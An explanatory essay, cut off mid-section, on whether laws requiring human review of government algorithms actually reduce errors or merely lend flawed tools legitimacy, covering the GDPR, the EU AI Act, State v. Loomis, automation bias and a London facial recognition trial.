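# Do Human Reviewers Make Flawed Algorithms Acceptable? Critiques of Human Oversight Mandates

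## What rules requiring a human reviewer ask for

Many laws let a government agency or a company use an algorithm in serious decisions about people only if a person reviews, approves or can change the result. A law or official policy with this condition is called a human oversight mandate. They appear in European data protection law, in Canadian federal policy and in the rules that US courts and welfare agencies have written for their own scoring tools. People disagree about whether the reviewer makes the algorithm acceptable. The policy scholar Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies assign to them, so the requirement gives false assurance about faulty tools. Part of the disagreement is about what the reviewer is there to do, and mandates differ on this more than their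 similar wording suggests.

A benefits agency's software might compare a housing benefit claimant's file with past cases and produce a fraud score of 83 out of 100, which is above the threshold for suspending payment. The file then goes to a caseworker, who sees the score, the claimant's papers and perhaps a line about which facts raised the score. She can confirm the suspension or release the money. The software is the algorithm, a procedure that turns data about a case into a score, a classification or a recommendation, whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or a computer derived them from old records. The caseworker is the reviewer. If she releases the money despite the score, that is an override. If she confirms every suspension without opening the file, she is rubber-stamping. If the software suspended the payment without any human review, that would be a solely automated decision.

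Agencies that pair an algorithm with a human reviewer want both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion. Judges, police officers, teachers and social workers apply general policy to particular people. Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, explains that the public makes two conflicting demands of them. It wants them to treat like cases alike, which calls for fixed rules, and to respond to individual circumstances, which calls for discretion and so leaves room for bias and whim. No formula settles the balance between rules and discretion, but algorithms shift it towards rules, and even an accurate one cannot adapt to a case its designers did not foresee. Green accepts that in some research algorithms predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do, but also lists tools in courts, schools, policing and welfare with high error rates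 or with biases against women, minorities and people on low incomes.

Adding a human reviewer seems to combine the software's consistency with the caseworker's judgment. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) connect this hope to a list that Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air traffic control, with one column for what humans do better (such as improvising) and another for what machines do better (routine, repetitive work). They call reliance on such lists the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at, machines are better at". They object that combining a person and a machine creates a hybrid system with its own problems. Automation changes the person's job, often to prolonged monitoring, which people do badly.

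### Three kinds of mandate

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. All concern a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular output, rather than institutional oversight, which controls whether and how an organisation uses the algorithm at all. Green sorted the documents by their central principle.

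Twenty of the policies Green examined, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Argentina, Kenya and South Africa have similar default bans, while Brazil and Uganda allow such decisions but give those affected certain protections. Twelve of these laws and bills include an explicit right to human intervention after the decision. For example, a claimant whose payment the software had stopped could ask a person to review the case.

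Fourteen documents require human discretion. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, requires a person to make the final decision whenever a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high or very high impact. Ten of the fourteen come from Green's deliberate search for papers on contested US tools, so the count is a poor guide to how common this approach is among governments. One such tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, estimates how likely it is that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. In these ten documents, discretion mostly means that staff are allowed to depart from the score.

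The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" involvement. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in some circumstances, but requires meaningful human review of high-impact decisions. The word "meaningful" is there because an organisation can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal human step. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has advised that the GDPR's restriction still applies when a person merely rubber-stamps the decision.

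None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three common elements in them: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the algorithm works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. The reviewer also needs time, since a caseworker with two minutes per file cannot weigh all that information. Meaningful human involvement is therefore review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. The caseworker arguably satisfies a rule like Canada's by making the decision, but under a rule like Washington's, the agency should also be able to show that she could have decided otherwise.

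### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means automated evaluation of personal characteristics, such as health, finances or reliability. Stopping a housing benefit plainly qualifies as significant, but choosing which advertisement to show someone usually does not.

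An organisation may automate the whole decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Even under an exception, a solely automated decision may be based on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, only with explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in both cases.

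A benefits agency would normally have to rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. It has no contract with the claimant, and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly consent freely.

Article 22 therefore provides for human involvement at two points. The article does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision before it is made. When a contract or consent permits full automation, a person must be available afterwards to anyone who asks. The article sets no standard of accuracy for either person.

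### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to "high-risk" systems. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Some high-risk systems are products, or safety parts of products, that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as helping public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

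How much oversight the article demands depends on the risk, on the system's autonomy and on the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. In either case the people who oversee the system must be able, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results;
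- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive the need for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

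Article 14 is far more specific than Article 22, and it names automation bias, the psychological problem that critics worry about most. But it requires only that overseers be aware of this bias, and people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it. Article 14 also does not set a figure for the errors that overseers must catch, though the word "effectively" may come to imply one through technical standards or court rulings.

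Those standards are late, and the article does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" of July 2026, cites delays to the standards and to national governance arrangements among its reasons for easing the burden on companies. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that runs a fraud score today and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore go without Article 14 oversight for more than three years, though the GDPR applies in the meantime.

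### What the reviewer is for

Lawmakers who require a human rarely state what they want the human to accomplish. Crootof and colleagues point out that without a stated goal, nobody can tell whether the requirement has worked. They identify nine roles for the human, and one person may fill several at once. The right-hand column applies each role to the benefit claim.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the benefit case |
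|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Release the money when the score rests on another person's records |
| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | Halt all suspensions after a faulty software update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Tell the claimant why payment stopped |
| Dignitary | Protect the affected person from treatment as an object | Hear the claimant's own account |
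| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Sign the decision and answer for it |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something about automation | Appear in the agency's policy as a safeguard |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Limit suspensions to the number that staff can read |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Stay employed |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Help the claimant with the online form |

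Most people have the corrective role in mind, and how well a reviewer performs it depends on two rates. The catch rate is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000. A caseworker with a catch rate of 50% corrects 50 of those errors. If her wrongful override rate is only 5%, she also introduces 45 errors among the 900 correct outputs, so the total falls only from 100 to 95. When an algorithm is usually right, a reviewer needs a very low wrongful override rate to reduce errors by much.

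A caseworker who fails to correct errors may still do well elsewhere in the table. She can explain the suspension in terms the claimant can answer, which software often cannot do. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, whose study Crootof and colleagues cite, found that the more AI took part in a decision, the less legitimate people thought it was, although the source of the data mattered far more to them. But a reviewer's presence could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons she gives are the real ones, and if she does not understand the score, her explanation is a rationalisation.

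The argument from dignity splits in a similar way. The strong form holds that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, holds that respect depends on what the person does, such as considering individual circumstances or hearing a challenge. A reviewer who merely approves the system's output does none of this. Holding the caseworker accountable is fair only if she had the power, information and time to decide differently. Otherwise she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the humans now in such systems are stand-ins.

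Some of these roles work against accuracy or speed, but a legislator may want them anyway, so a mandate should be judged by its own purpose. Article 14 aims to reduce risk by having overseers correct errors and stop the system in an emergency, so evidence that reviewers miss errors counts directly against it. The EU's limits on automated decisions are based more on dignity. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave reads them as a response to the fear of reducing a person to a "data shadow". The same evidence therefore counts less against Article 22, provided that the reviewer actually listens to the person affected.

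### The Joint Committee's finding

On any of these accounts except the stand-in and the warm body, a person who is merely there achieves little. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights, likewise concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains the reasoning behind that sentence. He writes that a reviewer of an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. The reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

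The committee's standard is hard to meet. The caseworker opens the claimant's file because the score flagged it, so she begins with a suspicion that came from the software. To meet the standard, an agency might have to let her read the file before she sees the score, or mix unflagged files in with the flagged ones.

For now the standard has no legal force. According to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, the report contains 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations, none of which takes effect unless the government accepts it. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for a response has since passed with no commitments from ministers.

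## How requiring a reviewer can win acceptance for a flawed algorithm

If reviewers caught few errors and everyone knew it, a human oversight mandate would waste some money and do little else. Green thinks mandates do more damage than that, because people believe in them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The algorithm has known defects. It makes many errors, treats some groups worse than others, or ignores facts that matter to the decision.
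2. Lawmakers, courts and agencies answer complaints about these defects by pointing to a human reviewer.
3. Reviewers cannot reliably correct the defects.
4. Because the reviewer seems to solve the problem, officials and the public examine the algorithm less closely than they otherwise would.
5. The agency therefore keeps using the algorithm, and the harm continues with more legitimacy than before.

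The first and third premises are empirical. Researchers can measure a tool's error rate and test whether reviewers lower it, and Green reads the vast majority of studies as showing that reviewers can't do so reliably. The second premise concerns what officials say, and Green's 41 documents support it well. Allegheny County, for example, has defended its child welfare score by arguing that the tool does little or no unintended harm because staff are willing to use their own discretion.

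The fourth premise is a political claim about what would have happened without the reviewer. Critics might have pressed harder, or a legislature might have asked for more proof. Because this premise is counterfactual, it is the hardest to check, but the conclusion depends on it. The first three premises show only that a mandate fails to fix the algorithm, not that it shields the algorithm from criticism.

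Green also has a version of the argument that does not need the third premise. Some people object to police facial recognition because it extends surveillance, however accurate it is. A reviewer who caught every false match would not address that objection, and would make it harder for the objectors to win because the police could point to a safeguard that works. This version will persuade only those who already think the tool is unjust.

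### The override dilemma

Developers and agencies often cite overrides as proof that people remain in charge. The EU's data protection authorities and the UK Information Commissioner's Office encourage this view by warning that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. Green finds two possible reasons why an agency would want its staff to overrule an algorithm regularly.

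Green argues that if the agency doesn't trust the algorithm's predictions, it should improve the algorithm or, if that proves impossible, stop using it. Overrides are a poor substitute because people tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases.

The skill reviewers need to reduce errors depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. Take again the fraud software that is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, and suppose that caseworkers change 100 of its results. If a case has only two possible outcomes, each override either fixes an error or creates one, so the total number of errors falls only if more than half of the overrides are right. Caseworkers who picked files at random would fix about 10 errors and create about 90. If the software were wrong in 400 cases, random picks would fix about 40 and create about 60, so caseworkers would need only a little skill to reduce the total. Reviewers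 are therefore most likely to help when the algorithm is least accurate, which is also when the agency has most reason to withdraw it.

The other possible reason is that the algorithm leaves out something essential. Pretrial risk scores, for instance, do not cover everything a judge has to weigh. A reviewer could in principle consider the rest, but Green cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing. Green again advises building the missing factor into the algorithm or abandoning the algorithm.

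This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because some relevant facts are too rare and varied for any designer to list. A claimant's bank balance might jump because relatives sent her money for a funeral, and a caseworker who reads the file would understand that at once. Software that is right nearly all the time can still need someone to notice such cases. Dropping it would return every case to unaided staff, who may make more mistakes. Green's advice is most convincing when an agency expects to need overrides often, or when the factor the software leaves out comes up in almost every case.

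### State v. Loomis

Green's main example is a criminal case from Wisconsin. Prosecutors in La Crosse County alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

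The judge also received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses the person's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each from one to ten. A high score means that people with a similar history tend to reoffend, but it does not give the probability that this particular person will.

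Loomis scored high on all three. The background report warned that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still offered them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record under earlier supervision and the results of the risk tools. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

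Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check the score's accuracy. The score described a group, while he had a right to an individual sentence. The score also took his sex into account.

The state's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. The Wisconsin State Public Defender reported in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) that the vote was 7–0 and that the tool's developer says he did not design it for sentencing. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that came with the score. She held that a judge who weighed the score alongside other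 factors could still reach an individualized sentence, and that including sex made the predictions more accurate.

Her opinion nonetheless raises many doubts about the tool. Nobody had validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A second California study, in 2010, found that the general score met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence score did not. The news organisation ProPublica had just analysed the scores of some 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones, though Northpointe disputed that analysis. Bradley also noted that someone who has never committed a violent offence can score high for violence if they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age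 and have a history of failing under supervision.

The court dealt with these doubts by regulating the judge. A judge may not use the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every background report that includes a COMPAS score must list these limits and warn that:

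- Northpointe has withheld how the tool weighs its factors and calculates its scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a Wisconsin study, and any such tool needs constant monitoring;
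- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

Bradley expected judges to depart from the score when it did not fit the person. She cited the state corrections department's guidance that staff would probably disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. That figure estimates how often staff would override the tool, but it doesn't show whether they would choose the right cases.

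The judge who sentenced Loomis had never seen most of these warnings. The court upheld the sentence anyway, chiefly because the judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Bradley concluded that the judge "essentially gave it little or no weight".

Green calls this reasoning circular. If a score may only accompany a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, there is no point in showing it to the judge. It can improve sentencing, as the court hoped, only by changing some sentences. The warnings that the tool may be inaccurate and biased also conflict with the court's praise for its usefulness. Green thinks that if the court had such doubts, it should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved, and that if it did not want an algorithm to alter sentences, it should have excluded the tool altogether.

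The general rule can withstand this criticism. Bradley allowed judges to use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the conditions of supervision, and a score can affect those decisions without being the only factor. Her treatment of Loomis's own case is harder to defend. The sentencing judge cited the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation, and the court relied on his later assurance that they had made no difference. A defendant can hardly disprove such an assurance, and the judge himself may be mistaken, since Green's evidence suggests that people often fail to notice an algorithm's influence on them.

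Two justices who agreed with the result still worried about the judge's role. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction that would be hard to check from a transcript. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. A trial judge with less time would presumably find it no easier to know when to distrust a score.

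The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, welcomed the decision. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced the ruling under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though it also quoted the court's condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions. The company could now advertise its product with a ruling that listed the product's defects.

### Austria's "second opinion"

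In Loomis, a court cited discretion to excuse a tool's faults. Green describes an agency that did the same in its public statements, using research by Allhutter and colleagues (2020). The Austrian Public Employment Service used an algorithm to inform decisions about what help to give job seekers. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public objected, it called it a mere "second opinion" that a person had to review. Green argues that making both claims lets an agency take credit when the algorithm does well and blame its staff when something goes wrong.

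The two claims appear compatible, since a doctor can regard a blood test as precise and still treat it as one piece of evidence. But a second opinion is useful because someone has already formed a first one. If an adviser sees the algorithm's result before making up her own mind, hers is the second opinion. Calling the algorithm's result a "second opinion" is accurate only if the agency has its advisers assess the job seeker first, which a critic could check.

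### Does a reviewer make people more accepting?

Green's fourth premise implies that people think better of an algorithm when they hear that a person oversees it. Waldman and Martin tested this most directly in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022). They recruited 294 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read 30 short descriptions of a public decision made by a computer program about road repairs, school funding, police patrols, health services or parole. Each description gave an error rate between 10% and 50% and said that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, had told citizens about the program, or had done neither. Respondents rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a scale from −100 to +100. A separate group of 305 people rated similar decisions made by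 humans.

| Description | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing it | 8.94 |
| Program, with notice to citizens | −3.86 |
| Human decision-makers, no program | −8.72 |
| Program, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.39 |

Only the program with an overseer got a positive average, and it did better than human decision-makers on their own. With other features held constant, an overseer added about 11 points compared with notice alone. For these respondents, cutting the error rate by ten percentage points, such as from 30% to 20%, had about the same effect. The gain from an overseer was largest for parole, at 19 points, and too small to distinguish from zero for potholes. Waldman and Martin had expected the benefit to shrink as the stakes rose.

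These results fit Green's argument closely, with some qualifications. The sample does not represent the US population. The overseer was a hired professional, who may have struck respondents as more independent than a busy caseworker. Respondents also read the error rate before they read about the overseer, so they may have assumed that the overseer would correct the errors. Green would call that assumption a false sense of security. But the descriptions did not say how well the overseer did the job, so the survey cannot show that respondents were wrong to assume this.

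A German-language experiment found a similar effect when the reviewers were elected politicians. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, told each of 572 people about one of three ways to divide the EU's annual budget: politicians decide, an algorithm decides, or an algorithm makes proposals and politicians pass them. The budget was identical each time. On a five-point scale, people rated the algorithm alone about a third of a point lower than politicians alone, both for the fairness of the process and for their acceptance of the decision. When politicians had the final say over the algorithm's proposals, the gap disappeared. On whether citizens had any influence, a smaller gap of about a quarter of a point remained between the combination and politicians alone. Respondents weren't told that the algorithm had defects, so the experiment shows that a human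 decision-maker restores acceptance, but not that this happens when people know the algorithm is flawed.

Medical studies suggest that people still care about how well the system works. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, in Healthcare Purchasing News, reports an experiment in which people chose between imaginary diagnostic visits that used AI. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%, but the AI's performance mattered more. People also seem to react less negatively to an AI's mistakes if they see physicians as actively involved, as one of the researchers behind a study of medical errors explains in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*.

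Other safeguards do not always have this effect. Martin and Waldman (2022) found in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* that notices and impact statements did not generally make people see companies' algorithmic decisions as more legitimate. An agency that mainly wants public acceptance therefore has a reason to choose a human reviewer over an impact statement, even if the statement would do more to reduce errors.

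### Would agencies use the algorithm anyway?

Survey respondents do not decide which tools a government buys. Showing that mandates cause adoption would require comparing similar agencies with and without mandates, or the same agencies before and after a mandate began. Green's survey of policies makes neither comparison. It shows that officials offer review as reassurance, but they might do so for tools they had already decided to use.

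COMPAS is one example. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it as the statewide tool in 2012, four years before the Loomis ruling. By then, several other states had passed laws requiring judges to receive risk assessments, as part of a movement to reduce reoffending. The ruling removed a legal threat to a tool already in use. The judge's discretion was essential to that result, because Bradley accepted that a score that determined the sentence would raise due process problems. No one knows whether the court would otherwise have banned COMPAS or found another way to permit it.

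It is also not obvious that scrutiny of COMPAS fell. The court required every background report that used the tool to list its weaknesses, which defence lawyers could then cite. But a judge who reads the list is sentencing one defendant and can only discount that defendant's score. The warnings did not require anyone to find out whether COMPAS worked in Wisconsin.

The same uncertainty about cause affects the most natural reply to Green, that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. Suppose again that software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A caseworker who catches only 20% of them, and wrongly changes 1% of the correct results, fixes 20 errors and adds 9. That leaves 89 errors, so she is worth having if the agency was going to use the software anyway. Now suppose that staff without the software would have made 80 errors, and that the legislature approved the software only because a caseworker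 would check it. Then the mandate has raised the number of errors from 80 to 89. Green's argument is strong only in the second situation, and there is seldom good evidence about which situation an agency was in.

The court also had reasons other than accuracy for insisting on discretion. COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending and identifies needs for treatment, but a sentence also has to punish and deter. A judge could not work out from its predictions, however accurate, how much punishment a crime deserves. A judge who must explain a sentence also gives the defendant reasons to challenge on appeal. These are good reasons to have a judge, even if judges turned out to be worse than COMPAS at prediction. They are weaker reasons for showing the judge the score, particularly if it draws the judge's attention towards risk and away from the other purposes of a sentence.

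Green objects to treating a reviewer's presence as sufficient reason to use an algorithm that would be unacceptable without one. Green would instead require the agency to justify the algorithm before using it, with evidence that reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. Green does not want governments to run algorithms without reviewers or to give up algorithms entirely. Green accepts that better design and training could improve review to some extent, but considers how much an open empirical question.

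## Why reviewers miss an algorithm's errors

Whether a reviewer lowers the number of wrong decisions depends on three rates. Let e be the algorithm's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f her wrongful override rate. The errors she misses make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − e)f, so the error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more than she adds. This happens when e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f, where e is the algorithm's error rate, c is the share of its errors she catches, and f is the share of its correct results she wrongly changes. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer catches 30% of those errors but wrongly changes 5% of the correct results. The errors she misses make up 7% of all cases and the ones she adds make up 4.5%, so review raises the error rate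 from 10% to 11.5%. If she wrongly changed only 2% of the correct results, the rate would fall slightly, to 8.8%.

This condition gets harder to meet as the algorithm improves. The catch rate must be more than nine times the wrongful override rate when the algorithm's error rate is 10%, and more than 99 times when it is 1%. At a 1% error rate, even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than she removed if she wrongly changed more than about 1% of the correct results.

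The formula treats every decision as a yes or a no and all errors as equally bad, though some errors are often worse than others. Suppose a caseworker reviews 1,000 proposed benefit suspensions at the rates that gave 11.5%. She would restore 30 payments to people entitled to them and let 45 improper claims through. A legislature that considers a wrongful suspension more than one and a half times as bad as an improper payment would still want her to review the suspensions.

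The formula also needs a correct answer to compare each decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that for many decisions a correct answer is hard to establish. In their hiring example, the company that built the software may have tested it against a statistical measure of fairness, but a reviewer who has to protect applicants' rights must consider EU discrimination law, which depends more on context and judges' intuition.

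### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice despite contradictory evidence. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article about human control of AI, reports that pilots in flight simulators made both. They overlooked problems the system had missed and followed faulty prompts without cross-checking. Error rates reached around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

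Many review procedures make errors of omission unavoidable. If a benefits agency sends its caseworkers only the files that its software flags, even alert caseworkers can't catch the claims the software wrongly passed, because they never see them.

A London Metropolitan Police trial of live facial recognition let researchers observe possible errors of commission. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watch list. When the software flagged a match, officers in a control room compared the two images and decided whether to have the person stopped. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the ten test deployments and analysed 42 matches for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*.

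| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers accepted it, and an identity check showed the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers accepted it, and an identity check confirmed the match | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 of the 42 matches (62%) but could confirm only eight of the 42 (19%). In *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Fussey and Murray call this tendency to accept a match a "presumption to intervene" and conclude that officers greatly overestimated the system's credibility.

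The gap between 62% and 19% overstates the problem, because the four people who got away count as wrong matches in the 19% figure. The share of wrong matches that officers rejected is more informative, but it can't be calculated exactly because nobody checked the 16 rejected matches. It was at most 53% (16 of 30), which assumes that all 16 rejected matches were wrong and that the four people who got away were correct matches.

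Besides automation bias, officers may have accepted doubtful matches because they only had to decide whether a match was credible enough for an identity check, not whether it was certainly right. An officer who thinks a brief stop does little harm might order one on modest suspicion. The officers did help somewhat, sparing up to 16 people a mistaken stop, but with so many wrong matches, they did not need much skill to improve on the software.

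The trial is old and small, and newer software may make fewer mistakes. But police use of such software has grown greatly since the trial. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected in October 2025 that police cameras had scanned more than three million people in London in the previous year.

Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that companies will treat the awareness duty in Article 14 of the AI Act as a duty to give notice. They argue that Article 14 should require measures that make the bias less likely.

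Laux and Ruschemeier also note that stronger warnings can have the opposite effect, making reviewers discount good advice. Suppose again that an algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, and that a reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct results. If a warning makes her more suspicious, so that she catches 50% of the errors but wrongly changes 6% of the correct results, the error rate after review rises from 8.8% to 10.4%.

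### Monitoring and loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. Green cites her work for the claim that this can make the remaining tasks harder and cause the person's skills to deteriorate. The operator must watch a machine that usually works and take over when it fails, with less recent practice than someone who did the whole job by hand.

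A caseworker who reviews 20 files a day from software with a 1% error rate will see about one error a week. To catch it, she has to read every file carefully, even though 99 in 100 are correct. People who must confirm each step an AI agent takes face a more extreme version of this problem. If nobody later tells the caseworker which decisions were wrong, she also cannot learn what an error looks like.

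The World Economic Forum article extends the point about skill, describing an "oversight paradox" in which people stay competent to check a system by doing the work themselves, but the system now does that work. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing when someone has strategically left out a clause. The article concludes that better AI can weaken oversight, and recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot.

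The argument is plausible, but the lawyer is hypothetical, and the article includes no measurements of reviewers before and after they began to rely on AI. Weaker oversight also need not mean more errors. If a system has a 10% error rate and a reviewer corrects half the errors without adding any of her own, the final error rate is 5%. If the system's error rate then falls to 2% and the reviewer stops changing anything, the final rate falls to 2%. Loss of skill matters most when the system fails suddenly, or when it makes rare errors that do great harm.

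A reviewer can also fall behind without losing any skill if the system becomes more accurate than she is. On a test of doctoral-level science questions that the World Economic Forum article cites, human experts answer about 65% correctly, and the leading model in 2026 answers about 94%. An expert who replaced all the model's answers with her own would raise the error rate from about 6% to about 35%. She might still recognise particular mistakes, but she would have to know which of her many disagreements with the model were justified.

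### Caseload and time

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) cites studies which found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance on decision aids. Decisions in London's control rooms had to be quick because each match concerned someone who was walking past. Officers lost four of the 26 people they wanted to stop, so hesitation carried a visible risk. It is unclear whether this pressure made them accept more matches, because the trial did not compare hurried decisions with slower ones.

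In an office, management decides how long reviewers can spend on each file. Suppose an agency's software flags 1,000 files a month. If a caseworker needs half an hour to assess each file independently, the agency has to pay for 500 hours. At two minutes a file, it pays for about 33. An agency that bought the software to save labour will be reluctant to spend the saving on review, and a caseworker with two minutes can do little more than check that the score belongs to the right person.

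Laux and Ruschemeier observe that Article 14 of the AI Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the deployer controls some of its causes, including workload and the working environment. For example, the provider can improve the screen that displays the score but cannot hire more caseworkers to reduce the workload.

### Missing reasons and missing powers

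The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how little a careful reviewer can do without information. The tax authorities used a model to score applications by their risk of inaccuracy, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. When the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand but was not told why the score was high. People who asked what mistake they had made got no answer, partly because the civil servants did not know either, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*.

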